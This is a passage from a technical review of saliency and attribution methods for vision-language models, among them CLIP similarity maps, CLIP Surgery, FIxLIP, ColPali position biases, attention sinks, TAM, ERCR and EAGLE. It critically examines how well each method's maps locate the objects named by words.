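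cos(I, T) ≈ Σₜ ψₜ · T / (|I| |T|)

Each term is the contribution of one token, which is nearly always a patch. The contribution depends on both the length of the vector the patch passes on and that vector's cosine with the text. Suppose one patch passes on a vector of length 0.1 with a cosine of 0.6, and another passes on a vector of length 1 with a cosine of 0.2. The first is more similar to the text, but it contributes only 0.06, compared with 0.20 for the second (before dividing both by |I|). Yu and colleagues display the cosines, so even their maps leave out the vectors' lengths.

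They compared these maps with maps from the patches' own final vectors, using a photograph showing a blanket and a computer. The class-token map moved to whichever object was named in the query. The other map hardly changed and still highlighted the blanket and a chair when the computer was named. This is only one photograph judged by eye, but this result would be expected if the final patch vectors play no part in the score.

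Yu and colleagues had to reverse the second map before using it, because patches over the background or large areas of one colour matched the text better than patches over objects. They suggest that the model uses patches with little content to store information about the rest of the image. Such a patch might match "blanket" and "computer" about equally well, which would also explain why the map hardly changed.

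### Similarity maps that highlight the background

*Exploring Visual Interpretability for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (2022) had already attributed this reversal to the pooling step that combines the patches into one image vector. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, then measured it for five versions of CLIP on four datasets with object outlines. They scaled each similarity map from 0 to 1 and subtracted the mean score outside the object from the mean score inside it. The difference was negative in all 20 combinations, ranging from −0.10 to −0.28. When they applied Grad-CAM to a transformer version of CLIP, it also scored the background higher on all four datasets. The method of Chefer and colleagues scored the object higher, but only by 0.04 to 0.08.

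Li and colleagues also made a map for an empty string. It had many of the same bright spots as the maps for real class names, so these spots cannot be due to the word being explained.

Their proposed repair, CLIP Surgery, keeps CLIP's weights but changes how the network uses them. Normal attention compares one set of vectors (Q) with another (K) and uses the result to mix a third (V). CLIP Surgery compares the V vectors with each other instead, so that each patch mostly receives information from patches that resemble it:

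softmax(s · QKᵀ)V becomes softmax(s · VVᵀ)V

where s is a scaling factor. With this and some further changes, the difference between object and background rose to between 0.28 and 0.45. In one test, changing the attention in the last layer alone raised it from −0.17 to 0.29, which is good evidence that attention was largely responsible for the reversal.

CLIP Surgery's repaired map comes from a second path through the network that CLIP doesn't use to compute its score. The map therefore shows where a modified network locates the object, which may differ from what the original network used. CLIP Surgery also subtracts a weighted average of the maps for all class names. At each patch, this subtracts the same amount from every word's score, so the difference between the maps for "dog" and "cat" doesn't change. Rescaling the maps afterwards can make that difference look larger.

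A deletion test shows that the original similarity maps are misleading about the score as well as the object's location. Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*, removed patches from COCO images in the order given by each map and recorded the match score with the full caption. They also ran an insertion test, adding the highest-scoring patches first. The table gives the area under each resulting score curve for OpenAI's CLIP.

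| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of final vectors | 23.97 | 16.24 |
| Random | 20.47 | 20.47 |
| Method of Moeller and colleagues | 16.33 | 24.43 |

The similarity map did worse than random on both the deletion and insertion tests. Removing its lowest-scoring patches first produces the same partial images as inserting its highest-scoring patches first, but in the opposite order. So if both tests fill the missing patches in the same way, reversing the map would give scores of 16.24 on deletion and 23.97 on insertion, nearly matching the method that Moeller and colleagues propose. But if the example from Yu and colleagues is typical, the reversed map highlights all objects regardless of the word. A deletion test with a full caption cannot detect this, so a word-swap test is still needed.

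Similarity maps are still in use. Khan and Lee (2026), in *What does CLIP see per token?*, compare the final vector of each word's token with the final vector of each patch and average the result over 25 shifted copies of the image. On ImageNet-S, a set of ImageNet photographs with object outlines, the peak of their map fell on the object in 77.5% of cases, compared with 57.5% for CLIP Surgery and 18.4% for Grad-CAM. It isn't clear why their maps tend to highlight the object when those in the 2023 tests tended to highlight the background, though the different text vectors or the averaging may matter.

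CLIP's score compares only the class token and the end-of-text token. Khan and Lee's method discards both, so their description of the map as a decomposition of that score is hard to defend. They measure only localisation. Their results show that the remaining vectors contain usable information about where objects are, but not that CLIP uses this information to match the text.

### Maps that use the gradient of the score

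*Grad-ECLIP* takes its map from the attention layer, where patches do affect the score. The value for patch i is essentially

λᵢ Σ_c w_c v_ic

Here v_ic is channel c of patch i's value vector in the attention step, and w_c is the gradient of the match score with respect to the attention output in that channel. The factor λᵢ reflects how strongly the class token attends to patch i, using a softened version of the attention weights because the normal ones concentrate on very few patches. Only w_c depends on the word, so changing the word from "dog" to "cat" can move the map from the dog to the cat only through w_c.

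For a caption such as "A dog is playing with frisbee", this gives one map for the whole caption and doesn't show which region belongs to which word. A researcher can enter "dog" alone, but this changes the text and so the score that the map explains. To match regions to words without changing the caption, a method has to attribute the score to pairs of words and regions.

### Attributing the score to word-region pairs

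Moeller and colleagues do this with gradients. Let f(a, b) be the match score of image a and caption b, r_a a black image and r_b a row of padding tokens. They start from

f(a, b) − f(r_a, b) − f(a, r_b) + f(r_a, r_b)

which removes anything that the image or the caption adds on its own. They rewrite this as an integral over gradients along straight lines from the two reference inputs to the real ones. Because CLIP's encoders work separately, the integral splits into a product:

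A_ij = (a − r_a)ᵢ · (Σₖ Jᵃₖᵢ Jᵇₖⱼ) · (b − r_b)ⱼ

Jᵃₖᵢ is the average gradient of the image encoder's k-th output with respect to image feature i along the line, and Jᵇₖⱼ is the equivalent for the text encoder. Summing over the features within each patch and text token gives one number per patch-token pair. The map for "dog" is the set of numbers for that word's token, taken from the full caption. The numbers for all pairs add up to the four-term expression, apart from a small numerical error, but they add up to the match score only if the reference inputs score close to zero. The researchers also start from a late hidden layer instead of the pixels. By that layer, the patches have exchanged information, so a number assigned to one patch may partly reflect the content of another.

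The test used about 3,500 pairs of COCO images and captions, and covered objects that were the only one of their class in the image. The peak of the new method's map fell inside the object's box in 79.0% of cases, compared with 54.6% for a simpler gradient method and 21.4% for a map of the similarity of final vectors. On Flickr30k, the new method reached 72.1% and the similarity map 23.3%.

On images with two objects of different classes, the total for a word and the object it names was positive in 97.1% of cases. The total for a word and the other object was negative in 65.6%. So in about a third of cases, a word's map also gave the other object positive support. For example, the map for "dog" might support the cat. These cases aren't necessarily failures of the word-swap test, because the named object may still have had much more support, but the signs alone don't show how often it did.

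The researchers also replaced one object in the caption with a plausible but wrong one. On a small hand-made set of COCO captions, the match score and the attribution to the original object's box each fell in 95.2% of cases. On automatically generated captions, the score fell in 89.1% of cases but the attribution in only 74.1%, so the map reflected the change less reliably than the score did.

These results depend on the model as well as the method. With CLIP trained on the public LAION dataset, the same method put the peak inside the box in only 63.3% of COCO cases. After the researchers trained that model further on COCO captions, without boxes, the figure rose to 83.2%. Before this further training, the average share of positive attribution inside the box ranged from 0.92 for sheep to 0.07 for snowboards. About half of the worst cases showed scenes where certain objects usually appear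 together, such as bathrooms and baseball fields, so some of these maps may correctly show that CLIP relied on the surroundings.

Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, introduce FIxLIP, which finds word-region pairs by perturbation. It hides random sets of patches and text tokens, records the match score each time, and fits the formula

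score(M) ≈ e₀ + Σ eᵢ + Σ eᵢⱼ

where M is the set of visible tokens, eᵢ is the effect of token i on its own, and eᵢⱼ is the additional effect of having tokens i and j together. The sums run over the tokens and pairs in M. A setting p controls how likely each token is to stay visible. With a high p, the inputs look more like normal images and captions. Since CLIP encodes images and texts separately, 1,000 masked images and 1,000 masked captions yield a million scores. The main experiments used about two million scores for each explanation.

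For their pointing test, the researchers joined four ImageNet photographs and named one to four of the objects in the prompt. The score is the share of total attribution with the right sign, meaning positive in the named object's photograph and negative in the others. The chance score is 0.25. They call the method of Moeller and colleagues XCLIP.

| Method | 1 object named | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
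| Chefer and colleagues | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| XCLIP | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP, p = 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Baniecki and colleagues conclude that methods without word-region pairs fail this sanity check, but most of the decline from left to right follows from how the test works. If a method produces a single map without negative values for the whole prompt, and that map is used for each of four named words, on average at most a quarter of it can lie in the right photograph. The limits for two and three words are 0.50 and 0.33, close to what Grad-ECLIP scored. The test confirms that one map cannot separate several words, but it doesn't show how Grad-ECLIP would do with each word entered alone. The one-object column is a fairer comparison. FIxLIP's lead there is smaller (0.83 to 0.68), and both methods' scores varied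 considerably between images.

XCLIP scores highest when the prompt names several objects, but it did poorly when Baniecki and colleagues deleted image patches and text tokens together. They think this is because it leaves out the effects of single tokens and of pairs within the image or within the caption. It did well in its inventors' deletion test, which left the caption intact. These results are compatible if XCLIP is good at finding the region that matches a word but less good at ranking everything that affects the model's score.

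FIxLIP can also reveal matches that a pointing test would count as errors. In one example, the strongest pair linked the text token "doll" to a patch showing the printed word "dollar". This patch may well be what raised the score, although a person would not look there for a doll. *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (2026) applies the approach to a CLIP model for biomedical images.

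### Needle in a Patched Haystack

Document retrieval models such as ColPali do use patch similarities, because each query token contributes its highest similarity with any patch to the match score. Zimmermann and Boussard (2025), in *Needle in a Patched Haystack*, tested whether these similarities are highest in the right place. They generated pages on which one target patch differs from the rest and fitted each page to the model's grid so that no patch mixed two cells. There are four kinds of page:

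- a white page with one black patch
- a blank page with a single word in the target patch
- a page with one word in the target patch and a different word in all the others
- a page with the target word surrounded by "lorem ipsum" filler text.

For the pages with two different words, the researchers drew word pairs from 2,000 English adjectives and 10 invented words. They measured how close two words were in meaning by the cosine between their vectors in a separate language model. Ten pairs had closely related words (a cosine above 0.7) and ten had unrelated words (between −0.1 and 0.1). The researchers placed the target at every position on the grid and ran each configuration 20 times.

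The evaluation used four measures. Let sᵢ be the similarity of patch i, I the set of target patches (there may be more than one per word), pᵢ the position of patch i, p_max the position of the highest-scoring patch, and H and W the height and width of the grid.

Accuracy = 1 if the highest-scoring patch is in I, otherwise 0

Score = (1/|I|) Σ sᵢ over i in I

Rank = (number of patches j with sⱼ > the highest sᵢ in I) / (H · W)

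Distance = (smallest |p_max − pᵢ| over i in I) / √((H − 1)² + (W − 1)²)

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the highest-scoring patch is on the target, as in the pointing game. A rank of 0 means no patch scored higher than the target, and a distance of 1 means the highest-scoring patch was in the opposite corner of the page from the target. The score is a raw similarity, so it is of little use for judging localisation without the scores of the other patches.

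The researchers tested ColPali, ColQwen and the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma-3. ColQwen adapts its grid to the shape of the page and produces up to 768 visual tokens. Gemma-3 is a general text-generating model with no special training for retrieval. It condenses 4,096 patches into 256 visual tokens.

Accuracy generally rose as the pages looked more like real documents, and the peak moved closer to the target. Gemma-3 did best on pages with a single word, while ColPali and ColQwen did better on pages full of text. Zimmermann and Boussard attribute this to the two retrieval models' training on documents. Other measures didn't always improve with accuracy. ColQwen's accuracy rose, but its rank got worse from one kind of page to the next and improved only on the filler-text pages. More of the irrelevant patches must therefore have scored above the target on the pages where it missed.

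### Errors that depend on position

On the pages with one black patch, ColPali's highest-scoring patch was never the target. That is not much worse than chance, since a random map on a grid of 1,024 patches would hit the target only about once if the target took every position in turn. The target's rank is more informative. Zimmermann and Boussard report that the target was usually among the highest-scoring patches, but its rank varied from 0.01 to 0.98 depending on its position, so about 10 patches scored higher than the target in the best position and about 1,000 in the worst.

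The positions with unusual results included an O-shaped region near the bottom left corner. The researchers traced this region's results to ColPali's image encoder, whose output was already abnormal there before the language model processed it. ColPali also had difficulty along the edges of the page.

ColQwen had a different bias, a gradient concentrated towards the bottom left. On black-patch pages, its accuracy ranged from 0 to 100% depending on the position, and the positions with very high similarities formed a regular grid. On pages with a single word, accuracy ranged from 0 to 50%. The researchers suggest that how the models encode position, biases in the training data or the architecture could be responsible, but they did not test these explanations.

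Averaging over all positions hides errors that depend on where the target appears, and a test that always puts the target in the same place can make a saliency map look much better or worse than it is. Plotting accuracy and rank by position is therefore useful, as is including a blank page as a control.

### Related words as distractors

Related distractor words had mixed effects. The table shows how the target's average score and rank changed when the other patches contained a related word instead of an unrelated one. A higher rank is worse.

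| Model | Change in score | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|
| ColPali | −0.097 | +0.032 |
| ColQwen | +0.015 | +0.087 |
| Gemma-3 | +0.011 | −0.144 |

As one might expect, related words made it harder for ColPali and ColQwen to single out the target, but they made it easier for Gemma-3. Zimmermann and Boussard suggest that retrieval training teaches a model to match individual tokens, which makes the model more likely to confuse related words. This is plausible, but Gemma-3 differs from the other two in more than its training. There were also only ten word pairs of each kind, so a few unusual pairs could have a large effect on the averages.

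### What a misplaced peak means in a retrieval model

The benchmark's pages are very simple, whereas real documents contain tables, figures and several words related to the query. The models did better as the pages became more realistic, so the failures on nearly empty pages may overstate the problem. The study also covers only three models, and newer retrieval models may not share the same position biases.

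Zimmermann and Boussard argue that cosine similarity is a poor basis for saliency maps because it has no direct link to the model's decision. This objection holds for Gemma-3, which generates text rather than a similarity score, and for CLIP's final patch vectors. It is too strong for ColPali and ColQwen, where the similarity at a query token's peak enters the match score even when the peak lies outside the target. The peak therefore accurately reflects the last step of the calculation.

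Their other objection is more serious for these models. Attention mixes information between patches, so the vector at one position may encode content from elsewhere on the page. The peak would then identify the right vector but the wrong part of the image. Erasing the target word and running the model again can help detect this. If the similarity at the misplaced peak falls, its vector probably contained information from the target. If it stays the same, that query token's contribution to the score did not depend on the target word.

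## Results for words generated by multimodal language models

Multimodal language models are vision-language models that write text. They predict each word, sometimes in several pieces, at the position just before it, using the image and all earlier text. In "A dog and a cat", the difference between the maps for "dog" and "cat" therefore reflects both the word and the text before it. Perturbation methods remove part of the image, and the model may then write a different sentence, so the researcher has to supply the original text and recompute only the probability of "cat".

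A saliency map can fail to match the word being explained even when the position and text are correct. Researchers have identified several causes, which produce different test results and need different fixes.

### Attention sinks

On a photograph with a knife and a cup, LLaVA 1.5's attention maps for "knife" and "cup" have bright spots on the same unrelated patches. *See What You Are Told* reports that such spots stay in place for every word of the prompt and the answer. They come from visual tokens whose vectors have extreme values in a few fixed dimensions, which are 1415 and 2533 in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA 1.5. The token that marks the start of the text, a well-known attention sink in language models, has extreme values in the same two dimensions, so the vision-language model probably inherited the behaviour from its language model.

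The paper identifies sinks by the number

φ(x) = max |x_d| / √(mean of all squared values in x), with d in the sink dimensions

and counts a token as a sink if φ is at least 20. Most visual sinks lie in the background. When the researchers stopped text tokens from attending to the visual sinks, the model performed about as well as before. Blocking the same number of random visual tokens lowered its performance sharply. The sinks also pass on little information, because the vectors that the attention weights multiply are small. A bright sink is therefore an error in the map and doesn't show a region that the model used.

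In a word-swap test, sinks appear as bright patches that stay in place when the word changes. Suppose sinks hold 0.60 of the mass for both words, with 0.30 on the named animal and 0.10 on the other. Movement is then 0.20. After removing the sink patches and rescaling the rest to sum to one, it is 0.50. Removing the sinks is better supported than dividing by the map for a generic instruction, because the blocking experiment showed that the removed patches contribute little to the answer.

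The paper's own fix, Visual Attention Redistribution, changes the model. It selects heads that attend mainly to non-sink visual tokens and moves 60% of the attention these heads give to sinks to the remaining visual tokens. On POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether an object is present, this raised the F1 score of LLaVA 1.5 from 85.9 to 86.5. When the researchers applied the change to all heads, the model could no longer produce answers. These results concern answer quality. A map made after the change explains the altered model, a limitation shared by CLIP Surgery.

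### A few heads that follow the phrase

Averaging over heads can hide those that do locate the object. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, found that the average attention map of LLaVA 1.5 was sparse and noisy, while a few heads consistently highlighted the object that a phrase described. They select these "localisation heads" without using any boxes:

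1. For 1,000 image-phrase pairs from RefCOCO, take each head's attention from the last token of the phrase to the visual tokens. Leave out the first two layers.
2. Keep the heads that give the image enough attention in total. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA 1.5, the threshold is 0.24.
3. Mark the patches that score above the map's mean, group the marked patches that touch, and compute the map's spatial entropy.
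4. Count how often each head is among the ten with the lowest entropy, and keep the three heads with the highest counts.

Spatial entropy is

H = −Σ Pᵢ log Pᵢ

where Pᵢ is the share of marked patches that belong to group i. A single compact group gives 0, and four groups of equal size give 1.39. To predict a box, the researchers smooth the maps of the three heads, add them up and apply a threshold.

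Agreement with recorded regions is better evidence that a head follows the text than low entropy alone, since a head that always highlights one sink patch would have an entropy of 0. The heads the procedure ranked higher also overlapped more with the true objects, with a rank correlation above 0.7 in every model. With three heads, LLaVA 1.5 located the object for 86.5% of the phrases in RefCOCO's validation set. Shikra, a model of the same size that its developers trained to give locations, reached 87.0%. Across the ten models Kang and colleagues tested, the figure ranged from 73.2% to 87.2%.

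This is strong evidence that the maps depend on the phrase, although the researchers scored each phrase separately. Many RefCOCO images contain several objects of the same category, and a map that always highlighted the most striking person would fail for every phrase about someone else. However, the maps come from the last token of a phrase that the user supplied. It is still untested whether the same heads locate a word such as "cat" at the position where the model is about to write it. Good localisation also doesn't show that the model relies on these three heads for its answer.

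### Image information that passes through the prompt

An attention map from the generated word to the image misses visual information that reaches the word through other tokens. In *What's in the Image?*, Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) measured this indirect route in InternVL2-76B, a large open model, and repeated the analysis on LLaVA 1.5. They asked for descriptions of 80 COCO photographs and blocked attention between selected groups of tokens. A language model compared the objects in each new description with those in the original and computed an F1 score. The highest achievable score was about 0.8 because the comparison is imprecise.

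When the generated words could not attend to the image, the score was still 0.4. The model named prominent objects and even some spatial relations, using only what the tokens of the prompt "describe the image" had stored. These tokens made up less than 5% of the input but received over 60% of the generated words' attention. When the researchers instead kept the prompt tokens from attending to the image, the score fell to 0. This result is harder to interpret because the block puts the model in a state that never occurred in training.

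A direct attention map for "cat" can therefore show its part of the computation accurately and still leave out much of the evidence. Maps for details probably leave out less, because Kaduri and colleagues conclude that words for specific objects and attributes attend strongly to the matching regions, which they checked with an automatic segmentation tool. The middle layers transfer most of the image information. Attention in the early and late layers concentrates on a few positions unrelated to the content, so a map averaged over all layers mixes useful attention with outliers.

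A saliency peak on the named object is evidence about that word only. The same peak would occur if the model attended to every prominent object whenever it wrote a noun.

### Overlap with the maps of earlier words

When Qwen2-VL-2B describes a meal, the map for "fork" also highlights the plate, which the caption mentioned earlier. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, attribute this to interference from earlier words. Their method, TAM, comes from some of the researchers who developed CLIP Surgery and works as follows:

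1. Take each visual token's final vector and compute its dot product with the output weights of the target word. Set negative results to zero. This gives a raw map A, which amounts to the logit lens at the last layer.
2. Make a raw map in the same way for every token of the prompt and for every answer token before the target.
3. Compute how relevant each earlier token is to the target word, using the dot product between the earlier token's own final vector and the target's output weights. Set negative values to zero, and also the relevance of any token identical to the target.
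4. Average the earlier tokens' raw maps, weighted by relevance, to get an interference map E.
5. Find the factor s that brings s·E as close as possible to A, by minimising the sum of squared differences.
6. Subtract s·E from A.
7. Move a window of 3 by 3 cells over the result. At each position, sort the nine values and average them, giving the most weight to the median. This removes isolated bright cells.
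8. Set the remaining negative values to zero.

The factor in step 5 is s = Σ AᵢEᵢ / Σ Eᵢ², where the sums run over all patches.

"Interference" is a misleading name for the overlap between raw maps. If the image comes before the text, the causal mask prevents the text from changing the visual tokens, so the raw map for "fork" would be the same even if the model had never written "plate". The maps must then overlap for another reason, perhaps because related words have similar output weights or the patches over the plate also encode the fork. The final visual vectors also can't influence the generated word, since no attention follows the last layer. TAM thus shows what the visual tokens encode at the end of the network, and Li and colleagues say their metrics measure plausibility.

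The evidence that related words get similar maps is statistically clear but weak. Across randomly paired tokens, the correlation between the distance separating the two maps and how closely the tokens were related was −0.16. It was −0.36 for the most closely related pairs, so relatedness explains at most about 13% of the variation. Some of the overlap between maps may be correct, since forks, for example, usually lie next to plates.

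Subtraction can also make a small difference between two maps look large. In the word-swap example, method A put 0.45 of the mass on the dog, 0.25 on the cat and 0.30 on the background for "dog". For "cat", it put 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 on the same regions. If each region is one cell and "dog" is the only relevant earlier word, s is 0.97, and subtracting leaves −0.04 on the dog, 0.06 on the cat and 0.01 on the background. After TAM sets the negative value to zero, 87% of the remaining mass is on the cat. The map now looks excellent, even though the remaining mass is less than 7% of the original.

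The opposite error can occur if two words refer to the same thing. In a caption that mentions a "dog" and later calls it a "puppy", the raw maps may be nearly identical, and subtracting one from the other would leave almost nothing. TAM makes an exception only for repeated tokens. Its map for a word also depends on word order. In "a dog and a cat", TAM uses "dog" to correct the map for "cat", but not the reverse. A word-swap test of TAM therefore needs the same preceding text for both words.

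### Separate scores for object words and function words

Li and colleagues score two kinds of words. For nouns that match an annotated object, they threshold the map with Otsu's method, which chooses the cut that best separates the scores into a high and a low group, and compute the IoU with the object's outline. For function words such as "and" or "the", they expect no highlight. They average the thresholds of all nouns in the same image and report the share of cells in the function word's map that fall below this average. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two:

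F1-IoU = 2 · Obj-IoU · Func-IoU / (Obj-IoU + Func-IoU)

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the function-word and object-word scores, because a map that highlights nothing gets a perfect function-word score. Gradient rollout, which multiplies attention and gradients across layers, scored 99.5% on function words in COCO captions but only 1.3% on object words, for an overall score of 2.5%.

TAM raised the overall score for Qwen2-VL-2B from 30.1% to 39.1% on COCO captions. On GranDf, where the model wrote descriptions of about two sentences, most of the improvement came from function words. Their score rose from 62.2% to 89.0%, while the object score rose only from 17.9% to 18.7%. Only the object score is relevant to where the model located an object, such as a fork.

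### What a map for "with" should show

In one caption by Qwen2-VL-2B, the raw maps for "with" and the full stop were brighter than the maps for the objects. TAM made the first two much weaker. But this is a single example, and the function-word score doesn't include either token. Li and colleagues select function words by part of speech. They leave out prepositions because these can describe location, and their list contains no punctuation. It also lacks the verb category that includes "is", although the paper gives "is" as an example of a function word.

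The raw map for "with" depends only on the visual tokens and the output weights, so it is the same wherever the word occurs in the text. A bright map therefore doesn't show that the model used the image to choose that word. The map may be bright because the logit lens tends to return plausible next tokens, an objection raised in *LatentLens*. "With" and the full stop can follow almost any noun, so many visual tokens may match them regardless of what the image shows.

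A highlight for a function word or punctuation mark could be accurate if the image influenced the model's choice of that token. In "on the table", the text makes "the" almost certain, so its map should be nearly empty. But in "a man with a surfboard", the model could have written "on" instead of "with", and the choice may depend on whether the man is carrying the board or riding it. Similarly, whether the model writes a full stop or continues the sentence may depend on whether the image contains something else worth mentioning.

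Function words are therefore a useful control only where the image doesn't affect their probability. Comparing the probability with the full image and with no image isn't enough, according to *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, because it can rise and then fall as more of the image becomes visible. The paper instead reveals the image one region at a time, in order of importance, and computes

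influence = Σᵣ (pᵣ − p_min)

where pᵣ is the word's probability with r regions visible and p_min the lowest value along the way. A word that depends only on the text has an influence near zero, and its map should be close to empty. For a word with a high influence, a bright map is not by itself an error.

### Visual tokens that mix their surroundings

By the language model's last layers, each visual token has absorbed information from other patches. A method that reads each token separately may therefore scatter the evidence for one object over several cells, and the pattern can change if the patch grid falls differently on the object. Researchers can test for this by resizing the image or padding it slightly. If the problem is present, the map is fragmented and changes even though the word stays the same.

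Liang, Huang and colleagues (2025) present a method called ERCR in *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution*. They feed the image to the model at 50%, 75% and 100% of its size, make a raw map for the same word at each size, and resize the maps to match the original image. They then scale each map's values to between 0 and 1 and average the maps. A spot that is bright in only one map loses most of its brightness in the average. However, the scaling gives a map with hardly any evidence for the word as much influence as one with strong evidence. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a misplaced highlight survives the averaging if it recurs at every size.

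ERCR then subtracts a weighted average of the earlier tokens' maps, but its weighting is nearly the opposite of TAM's, which mostly subtracts the maps of related words. ERCR compares the 50 most likely next tokens at each earlier position with those at the target's position, and gives more weight to positions that have less in common with the target. This is meant to avoid subtracting real evidence for the target, which a related word's map may contain.

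The table combines results from both papers for Qwen2-VL-2B on COCO captions. All versions except the raw map include TAM's noise filter.

| Version | Object words | Function words | F1-IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw map | 21.2 | 51.9 | 30.1 |
| Noise filter only | 24.8 | 43.3 | 31.6 |
| Minus the plain average of earlier maps | 27.8 | 49.9 | 35.7 |
| Minus earlier maps with TAM's weights | 27.4 | 68.4 | 39.1 |
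| Minus earlier maps with ERCR's weights | 27.1 | 91.4 | 41.8 |
| Full ERCR, with three image sizes | 29.4 | 91.6 | 44.5 |

For object words, the choice of which earlier maps to subtract makes little difference. Subtracting the plain average works slightly better than using either weighting, which is evidence against the idea that specific related words, such as "plate" for "fork", cause most of the problem. Subtraction probably helps by removing a pattern that all the maps share. The noise filter alone adds 3.6 points to the object score, more than any of the three kinds of subtraction adds when applied after it.

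The weights mainly affect function words, which account for more than half of ERCR's lead over TAM here. The gain for objects is larger on other models. With InternVL2.5-8B, ERCR scores 32.2% on objects and TAM scores 20.0%. With the newer InternVL3.5-2B, ERCR scores 35.4% and TAM 29.7%. Neither paper compares these overlaps with those of a random map or a whole-image box, so they are hard to judge in absolute terms.

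In a sample of 479 object tokens, ERCR's subtraction removed 83% of the mass outside the object's outline but also 58% of the mass inside it. The remaining map is more selective, but its brightness is a poor measure of how much evidence the image contained.

Liang and colleagues also checked how the scores change when split words are handled differently. TAM's protocol keeps the best-scoring piece of each word, which requires knowing the correct region. Averaging the pieces' scores or using only the first piece lowered TAM's object score from 27.4% to 26.7% or 26.8%, so this choice had little effect on COCO captions. They also ran deletion tests, holding the generated text fixed. Li and colleagues had considered deletion tests unsuitable for these models because masking changes what the model writes.

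### Searching for the regions that produce the word

All the maps so far depend on values inside the model. *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* introduces EAGLE, a perturbation method that needs only the probability of the chosen word. EAGLE divides the image into regions of similar colour, 64 in the main setting, and scores a set of regions S by

F(S) = p(word | only S visible) + 1 − p(word | everything except S visible)

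The first term is high if S is enough to produce the word, and the rest is high if the model can't produce the word without S. EAGLE starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds whichever region gives the highest F. With 64 regions, this takes 64 + 63 + … + 1 = 2,080 comparisons. EAGLE then turns the resulting order into a saliency map. Each region scores lower than the one added before it, and the gap between their scores is larger the more F changes when EAGLE adds the region.

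EAGLE uses the probability from the whole model, so it includes evidence that reaches the word through the prompt. Attention sinks can produce a highlight only if covering them changes that probability. A highlight may still reflect the model's reaction to an unnatural, partly covered image. The search is also slow. On LLaVA 1.5, one map took 283 seconds, compared with 1.7 seconds for TAM.

The paper reports that EAGLE surpasses TAM in the pointing game for object words in COCO captions "by 36.42% and 42.63%" for boxes and outlines, respectively. The hit rates show that these differences are in percentage points.

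| Model | TAM, boxes | EAGLE, boxes | Gap | TAM, outlines | EAGLE, outlines | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 18.18 | 80.52 | 62.34 | 14.28 | 77.92 | 63.64 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 52.94 | 81.04 | 28.10 | 43.79 | 77.45 | 33.66 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 53.69 | 77.85 | 24.16 | 40.60 | 73.83 | 33.23 |
| InternVL3.5 4B | 57.75 | 80.52 | 22.77 | 46.53 | 77.55 | 31.02 |

Across all four models, the average gap is 34.3 points for boxes and 40.4 for outlines. Without Qwen2.5-VL 3B, it is 36.42 for boxes and 42.63 for outlines. As a relative gain, the improvement on LLaVA 1.5 alone would be over 300%.

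LLaVA 1.5 has a large effect on these averages. Without it, the gaps for the three newer models average 25.0 points for boxes and 32.6 for outlines. iGOS++, a gradient-based method, matched or beat TAM on every model, and EAGLE's lead over iGOS++ ranges from 10.5 to 22.8 points for boxes.

TAM's hit rate of 18% on LLaVA 1.5 may be no better than chance, because random pointing reached 11% to 27% on the photograph datasets that Zeng and colleagues used. Liang and colleagues, however, found that TAM's object IoU on LLaVA 1.5 was 27.7%, slightly above its score on Qwen2-VL-2B. The two measures could disagree if TAM's maps cover much of the object but peak outside it. Differences in how the two teams ran TAM could also explain the disagreement, so the low hit rate needs an independent check.

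The LLaVA 1.5 test probably used only 77 words, since all eight of its hit rates (four methods, each scored with boxes and outlines) are multiples of 1/77 to within rounding. EAGLE's 80.5% would then have a margin of error of about 9 points either way. Its lead over TAM would still be clear, but its 14-point lead over iGOS++ would be barely larger than the uncertainty in the difference, if the two rates are treated as independent.

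The pointing game also evaluates only the first region that EAGLE's search selects, because that region always has the highest score. The order of the other 63 regions does not affect the hit rate. EAGLE's better results on insertion and deletion tests are less surprising than its hit rates, because the search optimises almost the same quantities that those tests measure.

### Tests with one word and tests with two

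These studies mostly score one word or phrase at a time, and each team tested its own method. TAM is a partial exception because the ERCR and EAGLE teams also tested it, though both were presenting competing methods.

| Method | Text explained | Comparison with known regions | Evidence from two words on one image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localisation heads | Phrase in the prompt | Boxes and outlines | Indirect, through phrases that distinguish similar objects |
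| TAM | Generated word | Outlines | Test that exchanges a word's map for an earlier token's |
| ERCR | Generated word | Outlines | Examples without scores |
| EAGLE | Generated word or sentence | Boxes and outlines | Example without scores |

TAM's exchange test is the closest to a word swap. Li and colleagues replaced the target word's map with the map of a random earlier token. The object IoU fell from 27.4% to 6.2%, so maps differ between tokens of the same text. But most tokens in a prompt and caption don't name an object, and TAM is designed to leave their maps nearly empty, so the drop doesn't show that the maps for "dog" and "cat" differ or that each highlights the right animal.

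The examples for ERCR are more relevant. In one photograph, the highlight moves between a person, a shirt and a tie as the target word changes, and in another it moves between a person and an elephant. The person and the elephant are the better test, because a shirt and a tie fall inside the region an annotator would outline for "person". Without scores over many images, these examples show only that the highlight can move when the target word changes.

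COCO captions often mention two annotated objects, so the same data could be used for a scored swap test. The researcher would give the model the same opening text for both words and report how far the saliency map moves as well as the overlap.

### Longer answers

Newer models often write out their reasoning before they answer, so the image can influence the final word in more indirect ways. For example, a model may mention a badge, conclude that the person is an officer, and answer several sentences later. A saliency map that shows only the image's direct effect on the answer may not highlight the badge.

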